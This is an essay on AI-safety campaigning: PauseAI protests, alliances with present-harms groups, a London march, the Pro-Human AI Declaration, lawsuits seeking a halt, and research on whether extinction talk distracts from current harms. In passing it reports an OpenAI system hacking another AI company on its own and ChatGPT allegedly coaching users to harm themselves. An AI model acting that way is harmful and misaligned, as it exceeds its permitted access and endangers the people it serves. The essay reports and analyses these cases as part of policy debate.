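None of this quite shows that handing out a leaflet about deepfakes is a mistake. An astronomer who also warned about falling satellites would seem much less odd than one who posted about zoning. Replying to comments, the author calls deepfakes nasty but stresses the gap between harms that society will have to deal with and one that might end the world. That gap is a reason not to campaign on deepfakes only if people judge how serious a danger is by how the campaigner spends her time. They probably do to some extent, though a campaigner who explains how deepfakes and extinction are connected gives them less reason to be suspicious.

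The climate comparison also fits less well than it seems to. By the essay's own account, industry money did much of the damage, and AI companies would spend money against a disciplined movement too. Discipline would only give them fewer easy criticisms to make. A commenter pointed out that almost half of the people who might vote for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action, so the American pattern may not hold elsewhere.

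Another commenter thought that avoiding the left had already done harm, because safety-minded people who might have learned from the left to distrust commercial motives went to work for AI companies instead.

A movement with a single cause may also be too small to matter. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins forces with other constituencies. Transformer also cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. That needn't mean people reject the warning. A commenter under Soares's essay cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12% disagreed. Such mild agreement can give a politician cover to act, but it won't bring people out to protest.

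### Topical protests that lead back to extinction

Protesters need a current event to protest about, and few current events concern superintelligence. A PauseAI organiser who commented on Soares's essay in 2025 had once hoped that people would join for other reasons and later come to worry about extinction. After about a year of thought and some disappointing recruitment attempts, the organiser adopted a compromise in which PauseAI could protest about a topical issue, provided that everything it did kept extinction "front-and-centre".

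The organiser borrowed the idea from MIRI, which distinguishes "rock" material, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, from "wave" material that responds to the news. For example, someone might hear about AI risk on a talk show, look up the book, and then follow its authors for further news. A topical protest is wave material, and the organiser's rule is that it must bring people back to the argument about extinction.

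The organiser's example was PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025. Google had signed voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul the year before. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* quotes two of them: that companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", and that they should explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments are involved in the assessment.

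Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one on 16 April, with no mention of outside testing. Twelve days later it added a reference to external testers but didn't name them, and it wouldn't tell *Fortune* whether the British government's AI Security Institute had taken part.

The organiser thought the breach was beyond debate, but Google disputed it. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported the company's statement that it was honouring its commitments and that the institute was among those who had checked its models. The complaint about naming outsiders is the stronger one, because "as appropriate" leaves a company plenty of room on outside evaluations, whereas Google had plainly declined to answer a direct question about government involvement.

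None of PauseAI's three demands at its Google DeepMind protest mentioned extinction. The protesters asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) concedes that current models aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. But it asks how anyone will hold companies to their promises once models are that dangerous, if companies can freely break those promises now. The same page says PauseAI's ultimate goal is a moratorium on the most advanced AI. According to the organiser, the signs, the speeches and a comic sketch all gave extinction as a main reason to care.

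Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, in the *Islington Tribune*, opens with the warning that everybody could be wiped out and comes to the broken promises later. That August, PauseAI's open letter from British politicians took up the same commitments, but Nolan's account of it covers model cards, testing and a "dangerous race" to deploy more powerful AI, and never mentions extinction. Protesters have less control over what a journalist takes from a letter about testing procedures than over what they put on their placards.

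Google's promises suited the rule unusually well because they concerned the testing of increasingly powerful models. Chatbots that harm children would suit it nearly as well, but job losses wouldn't. Ella Hughes, who organised the DeepMind protest, also talked to the *Tribune* about law graduates and call centre workers, and in the remarks it printed she didn't return to extinction. *One year of PauseAI UK* is less strict than the organiser's rule. It describes job losses and autonomous weapons as important in themselves and as "a good stepping stone" towards talking about extinction.

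John Sherman's "side roads" also lead people to the subject of extinction, and the practical difference is when they hear about it. Under the organiser's rule, a man who stops to ask about a placard hears about extinction that afternoon, even if it makes him walk away.

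## The case for joint campaigns with separate messages

A group can put extinction on all its own placards and still march with groups that campaign on other issues. Campaigners who favour this want to draw on the large number of people concerned about present harms without giving up their own subject. They disagree about how closely the groups should work together. PauseAI US wants to bring everybody into one organisation behind one demand, while PauseAI UK prefers to join other groups for single protests and keep its own mailing list. Anton Leicht doesn't want a mass movement and would prefer small groups with narrow causes.

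### One demand for every complaint

PauseAI US welcomes anyone who wants companies to stop training more advanced models, whatever the reason. Its supporters include artists angry about copyright, actors who want control over digital copies of themselves, diplomats worried about the gap between rich and poor countries, climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes. Most of its leaders fear extinction above all, but they think the feud between AI ethics groups and people worried about extinction is silly, because both sides would gain if nobody built more powerful models before understanding what they were doing.

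The argument is that AI could go wrong in so many ways, including some no one has foreseen, that a law aimed at one danger will miss others. PauseAI US regards a pause as one of the few remedies that would cover them all. Campaigners don't need to convince a supporter who thinks extinction is nonsense, since she can want the same law for her own reasons.

A pause wouldn't address every complaint equally well, though. The programs that make deepfakes already exist, and they would keep running if work on more capable models stopped. Employers could go on replacing staff with today's models for years, and artists whose drawings were used for training would still be unpaid. A pause would protect these people only from harm by future models, which may matter more to an illustrator than to a woman humiliated by a deepfake. If a government offered actors strong rights over their own likeness, most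 of them would have what they wanted, and PauseAI US might lose the support of those who hadn't also wanted a pause.

### Separate names and separate mailing lists

Joseph Miller noticed that people in AI safety like broad coalitions until they have to work with groups that don't emphasise extinction. When he planned a protest with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with present harms, he found its organisers sincere and good to work with. He dealt with the misgivings by keeping PauseAI UK visibly distinct from Pull the Plug, with its own branding, its own sign-up page and its own demands, which were all about slowing down the most advanced AI.

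The sign-up page matters because whoever holds the list of names writes the next email. Somebody who registers with PauseAI will next hear about superhuman AI, even if they signed up after a speech about data centres. *One year of PauseAI UK* treats the group's name as a further safeguard, since campaigners often have short-term reasons to soften a demand, and a group called PauseAI would look odd if it stopped asking for a pause. But the name fixes only the demand, not the reason for it, and people can want a pause because of their electricity bills.

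The PauseAI organiser who wanted extinction "front-and-centre" at every protest was setting a rule for PauseAI's own people. Under Miller's arrangement, people protesting alongside them can say whatever they like.

### Narrow groups instead of a movement

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. He was writing two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, when several organisations had begun trying to mobilise people who were uneasy about AI. He thinks the argument about loss of control is too complicated to bring about mass protests, so organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. Those causes are easier to campaign on than AI safety, so they would tend to set the movement's direction.

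He thinks AI safety would struggle to hold them off, partly because its demands have to change as the technology does. A movement built around stopping at GPT-4's level, or around a fixed limit on the computing used in training, would by now be asking for something unworkable, and members often feel betrayed when the demand changes. AI safety also has no visible measure of success, because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths.

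Leicht also fears that deliberate organising would spoil support that already exists. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to drop a plan to block states from regulating AI. The opposition to the plan, which had champions on the populist right such as Steve Bannon, convinced them because it looked genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous year recruiting on the populist right, the plan's supporters could have dismissed the opposition as a fake grassroots campaign.

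He prefers groups that each speak for one constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made headway with legislation on child sexual abuse material, and he can imagine others for workers or artists worried about copyright. The public wouldn't think of them primarily as AI safety groups, so a blunder by one would do less damage to the experts who advise governments.

His complaint about shifting demands is strongest against demands for technical thresholds. He wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as taking Britain out of the European Union, but a ban on superintelligence is at least that ambitious, and Alex Sobel has since introduced a bill for one. The rules for enforcing a ban would need constant revision, but campaigners could keep making the same demand.

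Leicht's own example, the Leave campaign, is also more encouraging for PauseAI US than he intends, because it united people with very different motives behind a single policy and won. He replies that nobody could then lead the same people to another cause. His objection partly applies to a pause, because somebody would have to decide which systems it covered and when it ended, and artists would probably want different answers from people who fear extinction.

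His alternative seems to have a more serious gap, because a dozen groups like Encode could each win a good law without any of them asking for limits on superintelligence. That would be left to the experts who lobby quietly, and many campaigners turned to the public because they thought quiet lobbying was failing.

### The London march

Miller's arrangement had its first large test on 28 February 2026, in a march through King's Cross, where several AI companies have their London offices. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug and smaller groups. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had started Pull the Plug a few months earlier, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* Lurken told the magazine that there were "good points on both sides" of the quarrel between safety and ethics campaigners,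 and that they needed to come together to have any impact.

Pull the Plug wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and to carry out whatever they decide. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear from experts and then recommend policy. Another partner, Assemble, exists to promote such assemblies. When Miller announced the march, one reader predicted that binding assemblies would be a disaster, because much of the public has been wrong about vaccines and nuclear power. Another reader replied that assembly members get paid time to study a question and tend to reach sensible conclusions. Pull the Plug's demand could conflict with PauseAI's, since an assembly might hear all the evidence and vote against a pause.

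PauseAI's demand was narrower. PauseAI opened its sign-up page with scientists' warnings of human extinction, then called on the head of every AI company to support a "pause in principle", a promise to stop if every competitor stopped too and independent auditors checked that they had. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one. The other sign-up page, *March Against The Machines*, was about how AI is changing the way people work, write, think and talk to each other.

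The separation was only partial. PauseAI called the event an "AI Safety March" on one version of its sign-up page, but on another it used the title it shared with its partners, "March Against the Machines". The shared title is awkward for PauseAI, whose leaders try to keep their distance from general anti-AI feeling.

Transformer estimated that about 300 people were there at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account, puts attendance in the "thousands", but none of the organisers claimed that many.

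Nobody knows how many marchers came for each group. *One year of PauseAI UK* gives equal numbers for the two main partners, while one marcher guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people as PauseAI. Miller has since said that PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and that many people came for both. Even if PauseAI brought only 150 people, its turnout had grown a good deal since the summer, so the alliance can't explain the whole increase.

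Outside Google DeepMind, Maxime Fournes told the crowd that they had come with different concerns but the same conclusion, to slow down. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. At Meta's office, the host asked whether people trusted technology companies with their jobs, their data and their children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time. Irina Tavera of PauseAI warned about autonomous weapons. PauseAI's leaders also spoke about existential risk, according to Transformer, but one marcher who shares that fear complained that a PauseAI speaker never mentioned it. A group gains little from separate branding if its own speaker leaves out its main subject.

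Another marcher, who had never been to a protest before and expects superintelligence to kill everyone, came away with mixed feelings. This marcher thought that about half the placards carried PauseAI's messages and a third carried Pull the Plug's, so extinction was well represented on the placards, but it got much less attention in the speeches. Speakers attacked monopolies and complained about nuclear-powered data centres, and the marcher felt that generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies overshadowed the few references to extinction. A chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement made matters worse, and PauseAI UK's members argued about that word at length afterwards. Someone near the front started a chant about everybody dying, but this marcher was too far away to hear it. The marcher might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held with a group they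 disliked.

A full-time PauseAI volunteer, who had left a job in AI research and development, thought this account was about right but still wanted more joint protests. The march, the volunteer argued, was mainly for the public, journalists and the politicians who hear from them, rather than for people who already worry about extinction. The volunteer said that more people had come and that the "dilution cost was low". People who fear losing power over their own lives to machines also seemed to the volunteer to be partway to accepting the argument about extinction, and the volunteer thought the Extinction Rebellion veterans knew a lot about protest that PauseAI's members had yet to learn.

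The two were considering different drawbacks. Miller reckons that about 100 volunteers turn up fairly reliably when PauseAI UK asks them to, so the group would notice if a few dozen decided against joining joint marches. There was discomfort on both sides, as sayyesdono, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, disliked the "doomer" talk.

Afterwards people held an assembly, where they discussed in small groups what worried them about AI and what to do about it. Somebody from each table reported to the room, and one person then summed up the reports in a long list, with extinction first. At the new protester's table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three mostly about other things. Another table agreed that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp.

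PauseAI's leaders later wrote that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". Someone else who was there denied this and said that no one had changed their mind, that extinction was on the lists because people who already feared it had put it there, and that the organisers had settled on the pause before the march began. In any case, one afternoon is little time to win people over, and it doesn't show what becomes of such recruits over the following months.

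If journalists were the audience, the coverage is a fair test of how much the message was weakened. PauseAI's (2026) press release quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell comparing the race for superintelligence to Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. The *Independent*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *MIT Technology Review* covered the march. Smaller outlets often reported a milder message. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* led with the group of that name and described a call for regulation. In the *Spectator*, Lloyd Evans mocked marchers near King's Cross who delayed a bus and an ambulance while shouting that it was not too late to regulate.

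The Extinction Rebellion volunteer never mentions human extinction. A passer-by, who turned out to be a lawyer worried about his job, asked about her biggest fears. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but decided that data centres' energy and water use would be easier to explain to a stranger.

The *Islington Tribune*, by contrast, had opened its story about PauseAI's much smaller DeepMind protest with extinction. One report in a local paper doesn't prove much, but it does suggest that a small crowd with one subject can have more control over a story's first paragraph than a large crowd with several, and that the volunteer may have underestimated the harm from dilution.

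### One word, several meanings

A reader replying to Miller's announcement worried about "conflationary alliances". Members of such an alliance use the same word to mean different things, so they seem to agree until someone has to act.

Two examples come from the London march. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote that the marchers were asking for a pause, by which she meant one long enough for people to decide together what to build. A government could satisfy her with six months of public consultation. PauseAI uses the word to mean a halt, under a treaty, to the most advanced research until somebody knows how to build powerful AI safely. The volunteer also wrote about "a loss of control", by which she meant AI turning up in schools and workplaces before anyone had asked for it. Extinction-focused groups use the same phrase for AI that people can no longer correct or switch off.

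An alliance like this can backfire because a minister can choose which meaning of its demand to satisfy. If the minister chooses the easiest one, some members will sincerely call it a victory, and the others will look impossible to please.

Miller answered that most people he had spoken to saw the many other complaints about AI as adding force to shared policy goals. PauseAI US would add that supporters' reasons needn't match. Both replies depend on everyone wanting the same law, and the fear is that they may not. Careful wording is the better defence, and PauseAI had done that well. On its page about the march, it explained who would have to stop, on what condition, and who would check. But someone who signed up through the other page could have marched without seeing that explanation.

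### Who ends up steering the movement

Even an alliance that agrees on what to say may lose control of its supporters. Leicht expects populist causes to take over a safety movement from within, especially with an American presidential election due in 2028. A commenter on PauseAI's plans passed on a bleaker version of this fear from a private group chat. According to this argument, the people now stirring up opposition to AI aren't especially skilled politicians, and once they have made a lot of people angry, more skilled people will soon direct that anger and might use it for almost anything.

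The AI companies themselves could set up a consortium for "self-regulation", win it a seat on whatever panel approves AI research, and use the panel to shut down their rivals. Their own work would continue under an exemption for safety research, perhaps one written into the treaty. The commenter compared this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to protect the public from the railway companies, but which the railways may have ended up using to suppress competition.

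Other readers replied that even this would leave fewer companies racing than no regulation would. The commenter, who supports campaigning for a halt and was passing the argument on as a warning, answered that it might also make the surviving companies more powerful and harder to regulate later. That seems right, at least for anyone who thinks a single company could build a superintelligence that kills everyone.

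PauseAI's leaders took the danger seriously and described several safeguards:

- They want policy experts to draft the demand so tightly that nobody can quietly twist it.
- National chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the international body can revoke, and they pass important press requests up to it.
- The organisation stays non-partisan, so that no party can walk off with most of its supporters.
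- It trains volunteers to expect tricks from the industry.

A director of PauseAI Australia gave an example of the last of these. A volunteer had suggested ethical investment guidelines that would consider a company's contribution to extinction risk. Within minutes of hearing the idea, a representative of another chapter, who had worked on climate campaigns, pointed out that companies could use such a scheme as cover, and described how they had done this with greenwashing.

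These measures would probably help against drift inside PauseAI. They would do much less in a coalition, because PauseAI can't revoke a licence from groups it never licensed. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer found that the march fitted her own movement's three demands very well, and she used her account of it to advertise a march about climate, racial and migrant justice. This is a mild case, since allies are entitled to their own opinions. PauseAI US is a more awkward one, because the international body could only disown it in public even though it shares the PauseAI name.

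### A declaration without the word "extinction"

In London, the groups marched the same route with separate messages. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), by contrast, is a single text for everyone to sign. Representatives of very different organisations drafted it in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, and the institute published it on 4 March, four days after the London march.

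It consists of 33 principles in five groups. Many are about present harms. Under these principles, companies should test chatbots before release to see whether they make people more suicidal, and they shouldn't exploit children's emotional attachment to a machine. They should also label AI-generated material that people could mistake for human work. Others deal with monopolies, privacy and sharing the wealth that AI creates, and one would impose criminal penalties on some executives.

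The third principle matters most to extinction-focused groups. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is public buy-in and a scientific consensus on safety, the same two conditions as in the institute's October 2025 statement. Two later principles would require an off-switch for powerful systems and rule out designs that copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown.

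The declaration doesn't use the word "extinction". Its preamble lists risks to social stability, national security, prosperity, civil liberties, privacy and democratic government, and then to childhood, family, faith and community. When the institute announced the declaration, its president, Anthony Aguirre, talked about harmed children, lost jobs and power in the hands of a few billionaires (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). A news agency report published in Dawn, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), described a pushback against reckless deployment by Silicon Valley.

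More than 40 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Parents RISE!, the David's Legacy Foundation and the Heat Initiative, which work on children's safety, also signed. So did ControlAI, PauseAI and Evitable, which are worried mainly about extinction. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America both signed too.

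In one way, this serves an extinction-focused group better than the march, because a teachers' union has signed a text that includes a ban on superintelligence, and the wording leaves little room for a minister to offer a consultation instead. The public seems to support the ban too, since 69% of people in the organisers' polling agreed with it, compared with 77% for the principle against exploiting children.

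But signatories only endorse the "spirit" of the principles, so nobody can hold the union to the third one. Signatories also haven't had to accept, or even hear, the main reason for it. This will worry people who think drastic laws need supporters who understand the danger. A union negotiating over a real bill would have 32 other principles to fight for, several of which affect its members much more directly.

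The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a later alliance that Aguirre co-founded, already shows a hint of this. Its 50 or more member organisations want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its five lines of work include better-designed AI systems and incentives for companies to build them, but not a ban on superintelligence. Members can still campaign for a ban outside the coalition, and the Future of Life Institute presumably will.

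### A consumer group goes to court

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. One of them, Public Citizen, has worked for decades on issues such as drug prices and unsafe products. In their complaint, the non-profits object to companies treating unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

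Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, three of the four plaintiffs, had also signed the declaration. Supporters of joint campaigns can point out that a consumer group and a children's group are now asking for something close to what PauseAI wants, for the same reason. It would be rash to credit joint campaigning for this, though. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, recalls that an OpenAI system had hacked into another AI company on its own in July. The plaintiffs also took much of their language about catastrophe from the companies' chief executives.

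The lawsuit also shows how the two kinds of harm can support different parts of a case. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and a forecast of extinction isn't much use alone under that law. They therefore cite cyberattacks that have already happened and say that they have had to divert money and staff from other projects. They want a remedy as drastic as a halt because of the threat to humanity. Public Citizen put bioweapons and cyberattacks in the headline of its own announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

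Some American states have similarly combined present harms with the risks of more advanced AI in lawsuits against OpenAI. In October eight states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values. Florida had sued in June, partly over harm to children, and in September it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

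That motion was still pending in mid-November. But Claims Journal reports that after Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company's spokesperson added that AI policy should apply to the whole industry, not to one company. He was talking about safety standards, but PauseAI had attached much the same condition to its pause in principle.

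## What AI ethics groups object to

The partners in these joint campaigns have mostly been unions, parents' organisations and consumer groups. AI ethics groups, many of which were studying biased software and surveillance long before ChatGPT, have been warier. They make two complaints that people often confuse. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from people AI already harms, drawing attention, money and laws away from them, which suits the companies. The second is that extinction-focused groups co-opt other people's causes and good name while ranking those causes below their own. A campaign that opens with deepfakes or children is less exposed to the first complaint than one that talks only about extinction, but more exposed to the second.

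### Attention, money and law

The quarrel became public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* collects critics' complaints from that year. They said people worried about extinction had set out to "hijack" the conversation, so that regulators, academics and funders neglected discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. They also thought the other side was better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential jobs. Some critics were also bitter that companies had fired some researchers for raising present harms and then invested heavily in research on controlling future AI.

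In AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp report that the funder Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. One of its fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for a company, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't. A rule against manipulating users, by contrast, could cost the company money this year.

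Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, goes further in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He argues that while cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, AI executives talk up a bigger future danger, which makes today's harms look small and makes the executives look like the only people able to manage the technology. His main example is the EU's AI Act. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk didn't mention the collapse of society. By September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves. She later pushed to weaken much of the act.

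That order of events fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler one, in which companies lobbied against the law because it would be costly to them. Kayser-Bril also counts the March 2023 letter as a move by executives, because Elon Musk signed it and no executive who signed it then paused. But most signatories did not run an AI company that they could have paused.

Critics renewed the charge forcefully in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies agreed on the need for a coordinated slowdown (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that investors will pour money into a machine able to destroy everyone. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting a choice between apocalypse and salvation encourages people to ignore data centres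 and AI weapons while executives get rich. Timnit Gebru, probably the best-known critic of extinction talk, told the American news programme Democracy Now! that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). She thinks the companies advertise their products as superintelligent so that people won't discuss how unreliable those products are, and lobby to police themselves so that courts won't hold them liable under existing law.

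These objections are more convincing about executives than about campaigners. PauseAI and ControlAI want a law that would stop AI companies from doing what they most want to do, and a company hoping to regulate itself gains little from that. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. The group is known for campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare. Its director, Evan Greer, says nobody should trust "self-interested billionaires" to write the rules, but she believes them when they say the technology is dangerous.

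In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the fear of extinction is sincere, even among executives. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which more than half put the chance of extinction, or of something similarly permanent, at 10% or higher. He also links to an October 2013 debate about superintelligence in which Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, took part before he worked in technology. This is good evidence, but some critics never disputed that the fear is sincere. They complained in 2023 that talk of extinction helps companies hire staff and attract investors even when the speaker means it.

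sayyesdono, the London marcher who disliked the "doomer" talk, objected to it partly for this reason. The marcher heard speakers warn about AI while praising it as transformative, which sounded like free advertising. To this marcher "AI" is a marketing term for many different technologies, and doom is "the worst possible popular front" because it is so far from anything people experience. The point about experience is a reasonable one. The accusation of hype has been harder to sustain since July's hack by an OpenAI system.

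### Five headlines

If talk of extinction distracts people, those who have just read about it should care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

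Three groups of participants read five headlines each, with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in subject between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

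The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, which tests whether they distracted people from those harms. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

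| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
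| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, which is what we would expect if the distraction charge were true. That drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It didn't reappear in the larger third study, but that study wasn't an exact repeat. Its participants rated every statement, while those in the second study rated one chosen at random from each category, so a small effect on perceived impact remains possible. Whichever headlines they had read, people in the third study also rated immediate harms as much more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

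These results make it hard to claim that reading about extinction stops people from worrying about deepfakes. They are much weaker evidence about funding and lawmaking, because participants can rate every danger highly, but foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with three years of news coverage. Hoes was more careful than her paper's title when the University of Zurich announced the results, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

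The experiments are also less reassuring to extinction-focused groups than some of them assume. The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomed the result as settling the matter. A commenter replied that it shows only that fear of extinction doesn't reduce worry about present harms, and that nobody should assume worry about present harms doesn't reduce fear of extinction. The paper doesn't report whether headlines about immediate harms made people less concerned about extinction, which campaigners worried about diluting their message would want to know.

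### The argument, premise by premise

The same post quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic about AI hype, admitting that he was wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year before the experiments came out. He no longer believes in distraction either in people's opinions or among the coalitions that influence policy. He says the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order, despite a "general unwillingness to work together".

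Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to settle the question about policy by writing the argument out as premises. One of the seven philosophers and researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't neutral ground. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
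- It lets technology executives dominate the debate on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies keep the discussion on future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

A further premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is causing today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it and, if so, whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

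They accept that investment soared, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. That is plausible for 2023 but less so for earlier years, because Bostrom's book played a part in the founding of OpenAI.

On executives, they reply that powerful industries have always dominated debates about their own regulation, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. Kayser-Bril uses the same history to argue that AI companies are doing something new. Both are right that tobacco companies played down the risks of their products, so the comparison can't show what AI companies gain by exaggerating theirs.

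The reply about companies steering the discussion has held up worst. The paper found limited evidence that they do, and cited Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called his own product's biased images "unacceptable". That single apology was always weak evidence, and several executives have since publicly called for a slowdown.

The paper is strongest on legislation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophe. He objected that SB 1047 concentrated on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. If either kind of harm crowded out the other in California, present harms crowded out catastrophic ones. Biden's order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

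Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but not that distraction never happens. They don't claim that attention is unlimited, and they concede that some work on today's systems, such as cleaning biased material out of training data, might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, so someone has to choose what to fund.

### What happened to attention after 2023

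The paper bases much of this on a late 2023 check of whether ethics groups lost ground after warnings of extinction became front-page news that spring. The person who did the check works in AI governance and leans towards the extinction side.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, called Biden's executive order on AI "quite comprehensive", and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Such issues got less room at the British summit at Bletchley Park. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The British government said other international bodies were already handling those issues.

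The check's author then used Google searches to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 related subjects, people and organisations. Ten of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations and those for the linguist Emily Bender, a leading critic of extinction talk, by 0.4. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. The estimates depend on a simple model of what causes people to search, which the author admits is wrong in places. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, also gained Twitter followers faster around that time.

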